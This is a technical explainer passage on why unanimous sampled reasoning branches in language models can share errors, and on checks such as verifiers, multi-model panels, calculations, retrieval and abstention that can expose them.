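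Some of the improvement came from ordinary training rather than from variety. With Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, ordinary training on one answer per question raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.732 to 0.803. Training on several wordings raised it to 0.805 but also lowered the model's accuracy from 58.8% to 51.8%, which changes the set of errors to be detected. The clearest evidence for the idea comes from LLaMA3-8B on the same questions, where training on pairs of lists raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 69.5% compared with 69.3%. With Mistral-7B on SQuAD, though, the same training lowered the AUROC slightly.

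This remedy requires access to the model's weights, and Li and colleagues tested it on short answers, not reasoning steps. After the training, correct answers were also somewhat more varied, so a pruning threshold set beforehand would discard more sound steps.

### Training on majority answers

Test-time reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers. It trains the model on questions without known answers, rewarding each sample that matches the most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

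Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, and each round of training rewards the wrong answer, multiplying its odds by 1.5. The wrong answer's share rises to 69% after one round and 99% after ten. The chance that five samples all give the wrong answer rises from 8% before training to 94% after ten rounds, so disagreement among samples could usually have exposed the error before training but rarely could afterward.

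In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through this kind of training in three small models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% got worse. On MATH-500, the share that got worse was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the problems.

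The Llama model's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though it got worse on some problems, so large gains on others must have outweighed the losses. Among the problems that got worse or were never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the last third. So training could overturn a correct answer that was winning at first.

Rewarding the majority answer can still help when that answer is wrong. *CoRE* (2026) explains that a model's errors often scatter, so samples with other wrong answers rightly get no reward. The harm comes from rewarding samples that give the majority's wrong answer. By the end of one training run that *TRUER* (2026) examined, these rewards made up 82% of all reward errors.

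These experiments trained small models on the same questions later used to test them. They show how rewarding agreement can create self-consistent errors, but not how many released models were trained with such rewards.

### Errors inherited through a shared prefix

A search can also produce perfect agreement on an error that the model makes only occasionally. Sibling branches share a prefix, so if the prefix contains a wrong step, they all start from it.

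Suppose the shirt question also asks how much three customers save in total if each buys one shirt at the sale price. The original price was $50 and the sale price is $40, so the answer is $30. As before, five of eight first steps give $50, two give $48 and one gives $60. The program keeps one branch for $50 and one for $48, and samples eight more steps from each. After $48, all eight subtract $40 and get a saving of $8 per shirt. After $50, the steps split evenly between two sound ways to continue, with four subtracting $40 to get $10 and four first working out that three shirts originally cost $150.

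| Branch | Agreement, first step | Agreement, second step | Average | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50, then $10 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| $48, then $8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

A program that uses only the agreement among the newest siblings, or averages agreement along the branch, ranks the wrong branch higher. All eight subtractions correctly give 48 − 40 = 8, but they show only that the saving is $8 if the price is $48.

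Multiplying the scores ranks the branches correctly here, because the product estimates how often the model would take both steps starting from the question. The product still understates the $50 branch, because that branch's score is split between two sound continuations. Adding the products for those two continuations restores the full 0.625.

The next step after $8 is to multiply by three, which gives $24. If the model always gets this far from $48, and never reaches $24 any other way, then

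$$P(24\mid \text{question})=P(48\mid \text{question})\times P(24\mid \text{question}, 48)=0.25\times 1=0.25.$$

Agreement among sibling branches after the wrong step estimates only the last probability in the product, which is 1, while new chains started from the question estimate the whole product. If the later steps are sound, about two of eight new chains would answer $24 and about five would answer $30.

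A few fresh chains almost always expose an occasional error, but they usually miss a self-consistent one, which the model makes nearly every time. If the model takes the wrong step with probability p, then m fresh chains all repeat it with probability $p^m$. For five chains, that probability is 0.1% at p = 0.25, 17% at p = 0.7 and 77% at p = 0.95.

### How hard it is to recover from a wrong prefix

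In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly an early error affects what follows. They took correct solutions to AIME problems, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared. A model then continued from this text as if it were its own first step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 28.5% of these problems right, compared with 94.8% when the text was unaltered. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%.

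The inserted text was nearly a complete solution, which probably made the error harder to escape than an ordinary early mistake. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. They cut its wrong chains at various points and sampled 32 continuations from each. On 131 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 50.3% of the time when it started from the question alone, 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong chain, and 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a right one.

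A wrong beginning lowers accuracy but doesn't always lead every branch to the same error, possibly because the first 30% of a wrong chain doesn't always contain the mistake. Kim and colleagues also trained the model to continue from wrong beginnings. This reduced the loss in accuracy from 12.0 points to 6.5, but it also reduced the gain from right beginnings from 20.0 points to 12.1.

Recovery is rarer on hard problems. In *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) define a thinking trap as an early wrong assumption, unjustified leap or false simplification that later checking fails to undo. They found traps in 89% of 484 wrong chains from four reasoning models. The share was 93% for the smallest model and 80% for the largest. A language model given the correct answers located the traps, and human annotators agreed with it on 93% of a sample of 100. The problems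 were chosen because at least one model had failed them, so the 89% figure applies to hard problems, not typical ones.

With GPT-OSS-20B, restarting just before the trap led to the right answer 17.5% of the time. Restarting later, mostly from places where the chain already contained doubts about the trap or an attempt at an alternative, did so only 6.7% of the time. Even the earlier restarts usually failed, but a wrong answer can still serve as a warning if it differs from the answer of the branch under test.

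How far back a program has to go depends on where the error occurs. Chen and colleagues found 44.4% of traps in the first fifth of the chain, but *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) found that right and wrong chains were nearly identical at the start and that errors came mostly later. It tested different models on different problems, which may explain the disagreement. If its result holds for the model in use, agreement near the root mostly just shows that the samples set up the problem the same way. Since the program doesn't know where the error is, only restarting from the question is certain to go back far enough.

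Branches can also recover from a bad start by using each other's reasoning. When parallel chains could do this in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), a bad start lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 7.81 points instead of 19.88. But chains that have used each other's reasoning are no longer independent samples, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

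### When the correct step is in the minority

Pruning by agreement can also delete the correct step. If the counts in the shirt example were reversed, so that five first steps gave $48, two gave $50 and one gave $60, a rule that drops groups of fewer than three would keep only the $48 step. Entropy would fall from 0.90 nats at the first step to zero at the next, because every remaining branch would continue from the same wrong price. The search would appear more certain after the mistake because pruning had removed every step that contradicted it.

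The binomial formula in the previous section gives the chance of losing a correct step this way. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex problems, correct answers are often not the most frequent, because several solutions are valid or the majority shares a systematic bias.

*CoRE* tries to recover correct answers from smaller groups by using the model's confidence in each sample and the relationships between samples. Without either of these, its results fell almost to the level of a majority vote. The paper warns that confidence can mislead when the model is systematically overconfident in wrong answers, and Huang and colleagues found more errors of this kind after post-training.

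A search can instead reserve a place for the largest minority group. Lin and colleagues did something similar in training. While the winning answer was still changing, they gave a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. This reward alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.1% to 55.8%. In a search, two $50 steps out of eight would just meet that cutoff.

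Keeping minority steps helps only if the model samples the correct one at all. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors at temperature 0.7, the correct answer appeared only about 7% of the time for Mistral and 6% for Qwen.

### Warning signs and their limits

No sign reliably identifies a shared error, but several can show where unanimous branches deserve a second look:

- Agreement jumps from low to nearly complete in one step, as it did from 0.25 to 1 after the $48 step. The later samples may have inherited a doubtful step. However, agreement also tends to rise with depth on sound branches, and there is no jump if the wrong step was the most common one from the start. A program can see the jump only if it stored the earlier counts.

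- Fresh chains from the question reach a different answer. This is the most direct test for an inherited error, but each chain uses as many tokens as a full solution. The fresh chains may also be the ones that are wrong, and they will usually repeat a self-consistent error.

- The answer changes when the user rewords the question or removes irrelevant text. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), treats comparing answers to paraphrased questions as a separate family of methods from resampling one question. It would catch many of the errors that Simhi and colleagues provoked, because the models had answered those questions correctly without the extra text. But answers often change with wording. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found over 50% inconsistency across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. They also found that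 hallucination detectors pick up consistency, not correctness, so an answer that survives rewording can still be wrong.

- Chains with different opening words disagree. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that small changes to the first tokens, such as starting with "To" instead of "Okay," can switch a model between straightforward reasoning and reasoning that backtracks. Forcing varied openings may therefore reveal alternatives that ordinary sampling misses. It can also lower accuracy, and the resulting counts can't serve as agreement scores.

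- Two differently worded requests for an answer, made at the same point in a chain, get different replies. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, the replies matched only 45% of the time near the start of a chain and 87% near the end. A mismatch suggests that the reasoning is unfinished, not that it is wrong. The same paper examined 134 cases in which repeated requests to one model had agreed on a wrong answer. The model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of them. In 56.7% it had not yet reached a conclusion, and the other 18.7% came from the format of the request. Letting the chain finish might have resolved many of these apparent errors.

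- The final layer's entropy is high even though the samples agree. This needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. Its AUROC of about 0.7 comes from short factual answers, so a user would have to test it again on reasoning steps.

- The agreement breaks up at a higher temperature. In Mistral, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 reduced the share of confident errors that persisted from 68.4% to 44.1%. But the AUROC of agreement rose only from 0.535 to 0.548, which suggests that correct answers broke up almost as readily.

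- The question concerns something obscure. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects of middling to low popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views. This can help a user decide which kinds of question need extra checking, but it can't show which answers are wrong.

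## Checks that do not share the model's errors

When every sibling repeats the same error, the program needs a check that fails on different cases from the model. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two models each answer 20% of questions wrongly. For error rates a and b and an error correlation of γ, the chance that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=ab+\gamma\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

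Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, so the second model is also wrong on one in five of the questions the first gets wrong. If their errors have a correlation of γ = 0.5, both are wrong on 12%, and that share rises to three in five. When both models are wrong, comparing them can still expose the error if their answers differ.

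Other signals from the same model take the least computation but usually add the least information beyond agreement among branches. Other models and trained verifiers can add more. Calculations, program runs and documents can add the most, because part of the evidence comes from outside any model.

### Other signals from the same model

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The conversion keeps the differences between logits but loses their overall level. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two tokens with logits of 2 and 0. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, use the lost level as a signal, because earlier work found higher logits on material that resembles the training data. Their program samples n answers, groups them by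 meaning and gives each group C the energy

$$U(C)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer i and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token t. Lower energy means more confidence. If all the samples agree on two questions, with average logits of 20 and 14, semantic entropy is zero for both, but the energies are −20 and −14.

On questions where every sample agreed, semantic energy had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.5 because it is the same for all such questions. Semantic energy needs no extra samples, but it requires the model's logits. Ma and colleagues compared it only with semantic entropy, so it may be no better than simpler measures such as final-layer entropy.

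The score for silent reasoning failures that Shukla and colleagues propose also examines the reasoning behind an agreed answer. It has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

- how credible each step is, according to a verifier from another model family and, where possible, a calculation
- how well the reasoning supports the answer, including whether the answer changes as expected when the program edits one step
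- how strongly 16 samples agree on the answer
- how similar the claims are among the samples that gave the most common answer

The score is a weighted geometric mean, so one very low part pulls it down sharply. With equal weights, three parts at 0.9 and one at zero give a score of zero, while an ordinary average would give 0.675. In the paper's example, someone buys an item for $40 and sells it for $55. The model computes 55 − 40 = 10, then adds an unexplained $5 to reach the correct profit of $15. Other samples probably wouldn't repeat that adjustment, so the claims would have low similarity even if all the answers matched.

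The similarity part can't expose a reasoning error that every sample makes. If all 16 samples add 20% to the shirt's sale price, their reasoning is perfectly stable, and only the verifier or a calculation could catch the mistake. The score would also fall if the samples used two different sound methods for the same problem. Shukla and colleagues estimate that the full score, which is still untested, takes 12 to 25 times as many tokens as a single answer.

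*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports the closest available test. Qwen3-8B answered questions from MedQA, a set based on medical exams, eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Wang and colleagues expected samples that shared an error to justify it in different ways, so they measured whether the closing claims of the eight explanations entailed one another. This measure distinguished wrong unanimous answers from correct ones with an AUROC of only 0.587. The test may understate the value of comparing reasoning, because in the paper's example the closing claim just restates the chosen option.

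The average log-probability of the answer's tokens did better on the same unanimous questions, with an AUROC of 0.680, and requires no extra samples. But its AUROC across all the questions was 0.400, meaning that wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. A signal like this needs a separate test on unanimous steps before a program relies on it.

### When different models agree

Models from different developers may not repeat each other's mistakes. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, tested this with 15 models of 6 to 141 billion parameters on 11 tasks, including mathematics, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions. For each question, they split about 40 samples evenly among a team's models, took the most common answer, and used the entropy of the pooled samples to flag doubtful answers. For comparison, they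 also drew the same total number of samples from each model alone.

The benefits were clearest in 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models. On average, a team's accuracy was 3.7% higher than its median member's and 1.3% higher than its best member's, and its AUROC was 5.6% and 1.8% higher. These are relative gains, so an increase of 1.3% on an accuracy of 75% is about one percentage point. The teams overlap heavily because they all draw on the same 15 models.

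About 92% of these teams beat their best member on AUROC. When Till and colleagues required members to be evenly matched but not necessarily strong, only 68% did, because weaker models more often disagreed with correct answers. A mixed team can cost less than its strongest member alone because some of its samples come from cheaper models.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, used four larger models from different families: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each solved a problem once without seeing the others' work, and their most common answer served to pick one of 12 candidates that Qwen3-235B had written. Self-consistency picked from the same 12:

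| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Panel | Best possible choice | Panel unanimous but wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% | 4.0% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% | 0.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% | 14.3% |

The 20-point gain on AIME amounts to six problems, and the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. The GPQA scores are also oddly low, given that much smaller models scored above 60% on the same questions in tests by Hong and colleagues. Liu's settings may have lowered the models' scores, so the gains may differ in size under other settings.

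There is stronger evidence that panels benefited from differences between their models' errors. The average error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. When Liu kept panel size and member accuracy equal, panels of different models still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024 than repeated samples from one model.

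Liu also derives the chance that a whole panel agrees on the same wrong answer. Let a be the members' average accuracy, ρ their error correlation, and s the chance that a model which is wrong gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. For M models,

$$\text{Floor}=s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

With four models, a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the chance that all four are wrong is 7.0%, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. The chance that all four give the same wrong answer is 0.4% at s = 0.5 and 4.6% at s = 0.9.

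On MATH-500, panels were unanimous on 85% of the problems, and their unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time. Unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. Liu attributes the high error rate among unanimous answers on MMLU-Pro to its ten answer options, which supposedly force wrong answers to coincide. But more options should make accidental matches rarer, so shared misconceptions or faulty answer keys seem more likely causes.

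Liu's reduced version of the panel queries two models first and uses all four only if those two disagree. It matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024. But it is less useful for detecting hallucination, because it stops early whenever the first two models give the same wrong answer.

A second model can also check an answer without generating its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, a 2026 paper, measures how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, this measure had a higher AUROC than the first model's entropy for 12 of 15 model pairs.

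### Why panels sometimes fail

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, with no access to documents or the internet. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

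The contradiction comes partly from which model the vote is compared with. The models' average accuracy was about 0.75 and the median was 0.728, so the vote was much more accurate than a typical member and lost only to the top four. Till and colleagues would count this as a gain over the median member and a loss to the best one. The relevant comparison depends on whether the user knows in advance which model is best.

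The panel's accuracies also varied widely, from 0.577 to 0.905, and every model's vote counted equally. Liu likewise found that voting doesn't beat the strongest member of a panel whose models differ greatly in accuracy. Till and colleagues warn that a model with specialist knowledge can lose the vote to several models that share a mistake.

The questions themselves made wrong answers more likely to match. Each had only three wrong options, whereas a competition problem allows many wrong numbers. Several of the hardest questions also depended on a document that the prompt didn't include or on a court ruling from after the models' training. Models that lack the same fact may all choose the same plausible option, and adding more of them can't supply the fact.

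The 87% figure probably overstates how strongly the models' errors match. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model failed counts as 100%. Manrique and colleagues do not report what the figure would be by chance.

When models make yes-or-no judgements, those that err on the same item always give the same wrong answer. Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 such votes from 28 models in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. The models approved or rejected factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions with tempting misconceptions.

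Repeated votes from one model were nearly copies, with a median correlation of 1.00. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6. These figures estimate the correlation between underlying scores that would produce the votes, so they tend to be higher than correlations between the errors themselves. They aren't directly comparable with Liu's 0.47. In the simplest version of their model, where all members have accuracy p above one half and the same correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited majority vote is

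$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is about 14%, compared with 20% for one model.

Li and Hai also set the number of approvals required according to the harm done by accepting something bad and by rejecting something good. This lowered the average loss from 60.25 with a simple majority to 52.50, and accounting for correlation lowered it further to 50.77. When a panel votes on whether to keep a step, deciding how much worse it is to lose a correct step than to keep a wrong one may therefore matter more than modelling the correlation exactly.

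Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models gave the same wrong answers significantly more often than chance on 46 GPQA questions.

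The overlap in errors also varies greatly between pairs of models. On GPQA, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined every pairing of two models' answers in which at least one was wrong. Both models gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of these pairings for one pair of models and in 2.1% for another. A user therefore has to measure the overlap for the specific models and kind of question involved.

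### Trained verifiers

A verifier can judge a step while the search is still running, which a panel voting on final answers cannot. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, combine a verifier with ordinary sampling. For each candidate step, one trained model estimates the chance V that the step is correct. Another estimates the chance Q that a continuation from there will reach the right answer. The program accepts the candidate with probability

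$$w=(V\times Q)^\alpha,$$

where a higher α gives the verifiers more influence. If it rejects five candidates in a row, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher w. It builds five chains this way and takes the most common answer.

Suppose α = 1 and the verifiers' estimates lead the program to accept the $50 step with probability 0.72, the $48 step with probability 0.12 and the $60 step with probability 0.02. If the model samples these steps in the usual shares of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, 93% of accepted steps would be the $50 step. But if the model samples the $50 step only 5% of the time, that step appears among five candidates only 23% of the time, and the program can't accept it when it is absent, whatever the verifiers' estimates.

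Here are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over five sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Both verifiers have 7 billion parameters, and compute is in trillions of operations per problem:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single chain | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Self-consistency, 25 chains | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Same, with votes weighted by a verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
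| Beam search using V | 46.0% | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Beam search using Q, then a vote | 60.7% | 12,639 | 216.5 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

Verifier-guided self-consistency used about as many tokens as plain self-consistency but 6.5 times as much compute, because the verifiers also process the steps. In a separate test on three sets of 100 problems, it was still among the best methods at nearly every compute budget.

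On science questions, which differ from the mathematics that the verifier V was trained on, beam search using V scored 44.8%, compared with 56.0% for a single chain. Beam search always keeps the steps with the highest scores, including those that V has mistakenly scored too high. Random acceptance limits this harm by giving lower-scoring steps some chance to continue. A verifier is therefore safer as a guide than as the only reason to delete a branch, at least on unfamiliar material.

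The verifiers are larger than the model they check, so part of the gain may come from their greater ability, as it did with rStar. Fadeeva and colleagues didn't measure whether the verifiers fail on the same steps as the model. They also tested only models with up to 4 billion parameters, so the gains may be smaller when a strong model writes the steps.

### Calculations and running code

A program can test the $48 price by taking off the 20% discount and comparing the result with the $40 in the question. This takes almost no computation, and the result doesn't depend on how many samples gave $48. The weak point is the formula, because if the same model writes it and misreads the discount again, the program will correctly calculate the wrong thing. Deriving the test from the question is safer than deriving it from the step being checked.

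When the model writes code, the search can run the candidate programs on tests that specify the correct outputs. If no such tests exist, it can run programs from several models on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Liu did this on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. When all the models' programs behaved identically, they passed the hidden tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when their behavior differed. This method still relies on agreement, and several programs can contain the same mistake.

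Both kinds of check apply only to steps that a program can execute. A calculation can't show whether the model chose the right law, drug or historical date.

### Searching for evidence against a unanimous answer

Retrieval can provide facts that the model lacks. Ordinary retrieval may simply find support for the answer the model already prefers, so Wang and colleagues search for evidence against it. When all eight medical answers agree, their program does the following:

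1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the answer or favour another option.
2. The program retrieves up to eight documents from a medical collection.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with those documents in the prompt.
4. The program records the share of new answers that keep the original choice, and counts the answer as overturned if it no longer has a majority.

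A model may give way to any challenge, even when its original answer was right. The prompt therefore presents the challenge as a devil's advocate's question and asks the model to weigh the documents seriously, but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it. Wang and colleagues also varied the instruction and the documents separately, to find out which one changed the answers:

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers overturned | Right answers overturned |
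|---|---|---:|---:|
| Devil's advocate | Evidence against the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Devil's advocate | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Devil's advocate | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Evidence against the answer | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The content of the documents caused nearly all the changes, since the challenge alone overturned no answers. The comparison doesn't include a more forceful prompt, so it doesn't show how much the careful wording mattered. Other models may respond differently. Llama-3.1-8B changed far more of its answers, overturning 54.2% of the wrong ones in one test and up to 28.3% of the right ones.

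On MedQA, the challenge overturned about 14 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 646 right ones, so about two-thirds of the overturned answers had been right. The share of new answers that kept the original choice separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than a simple majority did, with an AUROC of 0.642. Combining this share with the comparison of explanations and the log-probability raised the AUROC to 0.730.

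The challenge took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers, and generated a median of 4,381 tokens. That is too slow for every step of a large search. The tests used multiple-choice medical questions and models with about 8 billion parameters. They show that documents can expose some unanimous errors, but they do not show that retrieval would catch errors in individual reasoning steps.

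### When a check and the vote conflict

A check that disagrees with the vote isn't necessarily right. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and ended with a 2:1 split on 686 of them. The minority was right in 25.5% of these splits. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided whether to overturn the majority, it made 70 correct reversals and 94 wrong ones. The paper appears to count a change from one wrong answer to another as a wrong reversal, so fewer than 94 reversals may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

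A small classifier that used features of the debate, such as how often each side endorsed the other's reasoning, made 39 correct reversals and 9 wrong ones. This result is more encouraging, but He and colleagues tuned the classifier's thresholds on the same questions they used to measure the gain. Neither result justifies letting another language model overrule a majority automatically.

Abstaining means returning no answer or passing the question to a person. Wang and colleagues use labelled questions to set a limit on errors among the answers the program does return. If a candidate threshold accepts n labelled questions and E of the answers are wrong, they compute the chance of seeing E or fewer errors if the true error rate were equal to the limit α:

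$$p=P(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le E).$$

The method tests 20 thresholds for each of two groups of questions, or 40 in total. To keep the overall risk of a mistaken guarantee within 5%, it accepts a threshold only if its p-value is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125. When the limit on the error rate is 10%, even a threshold with no errors needs at least 64 accepted questions to qualify.

With an error limit of 15%, the program answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those. The limit was easy to meet because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. With more labelled questions and a limit of 10%, it answered 22% and was wrong on 6.5% of those. Abstaining reduced errors, but because the signals were weak, the program also rejected many correct answers.

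### A combined procedure

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure separately, mostly on final answers. Using the parts together in a tree search is an extrapolation from those results.

1. Prune on low agreement only after the rule has passed a test on labelled steps from the same model and kind of question, and has beaten random pruning. Researchers have not yet shown that such pruning is safe. Where the rule fails, lower the branch's weight or keep the branch.

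2. Find the high-agreement steps that much depends on. If 20 surviving branches all use the $48 price, one calculation tests all 20. A step that affects only one weak branch can wait. This priority follows from the cost of the checks, and no experiment above tested it.

3. Use the most independent check that the step allows. Calculate numbers, run code against tests, and search for documents that could contradict factual claims. For other reasoning, ask a model with a low measured error correlation to solve the step without seeing the vote. Tests support each of these checks on some tasks, but not their use on individual steps. Signals from the same model can help decide which steps to check first, but they are too weak to approve a step.

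4. If a calculation or a program test clearly contradicts a step, confirm that the test matches the question, then drop the step. If a document or another model disagrees with the vote, try a different kind of check. Abstain if the conflict remains. The medical results support abstaining on some unanimous answers, while applying the same rule within a search is an inference.

5. Set the abstention threshold separately for each kind of question. When Wang and colleagues pooled labelled questions from two medical benchmarks, no threshold met any of their error limits, because unanimous answers were wrong more often on one benchmark than on the other.
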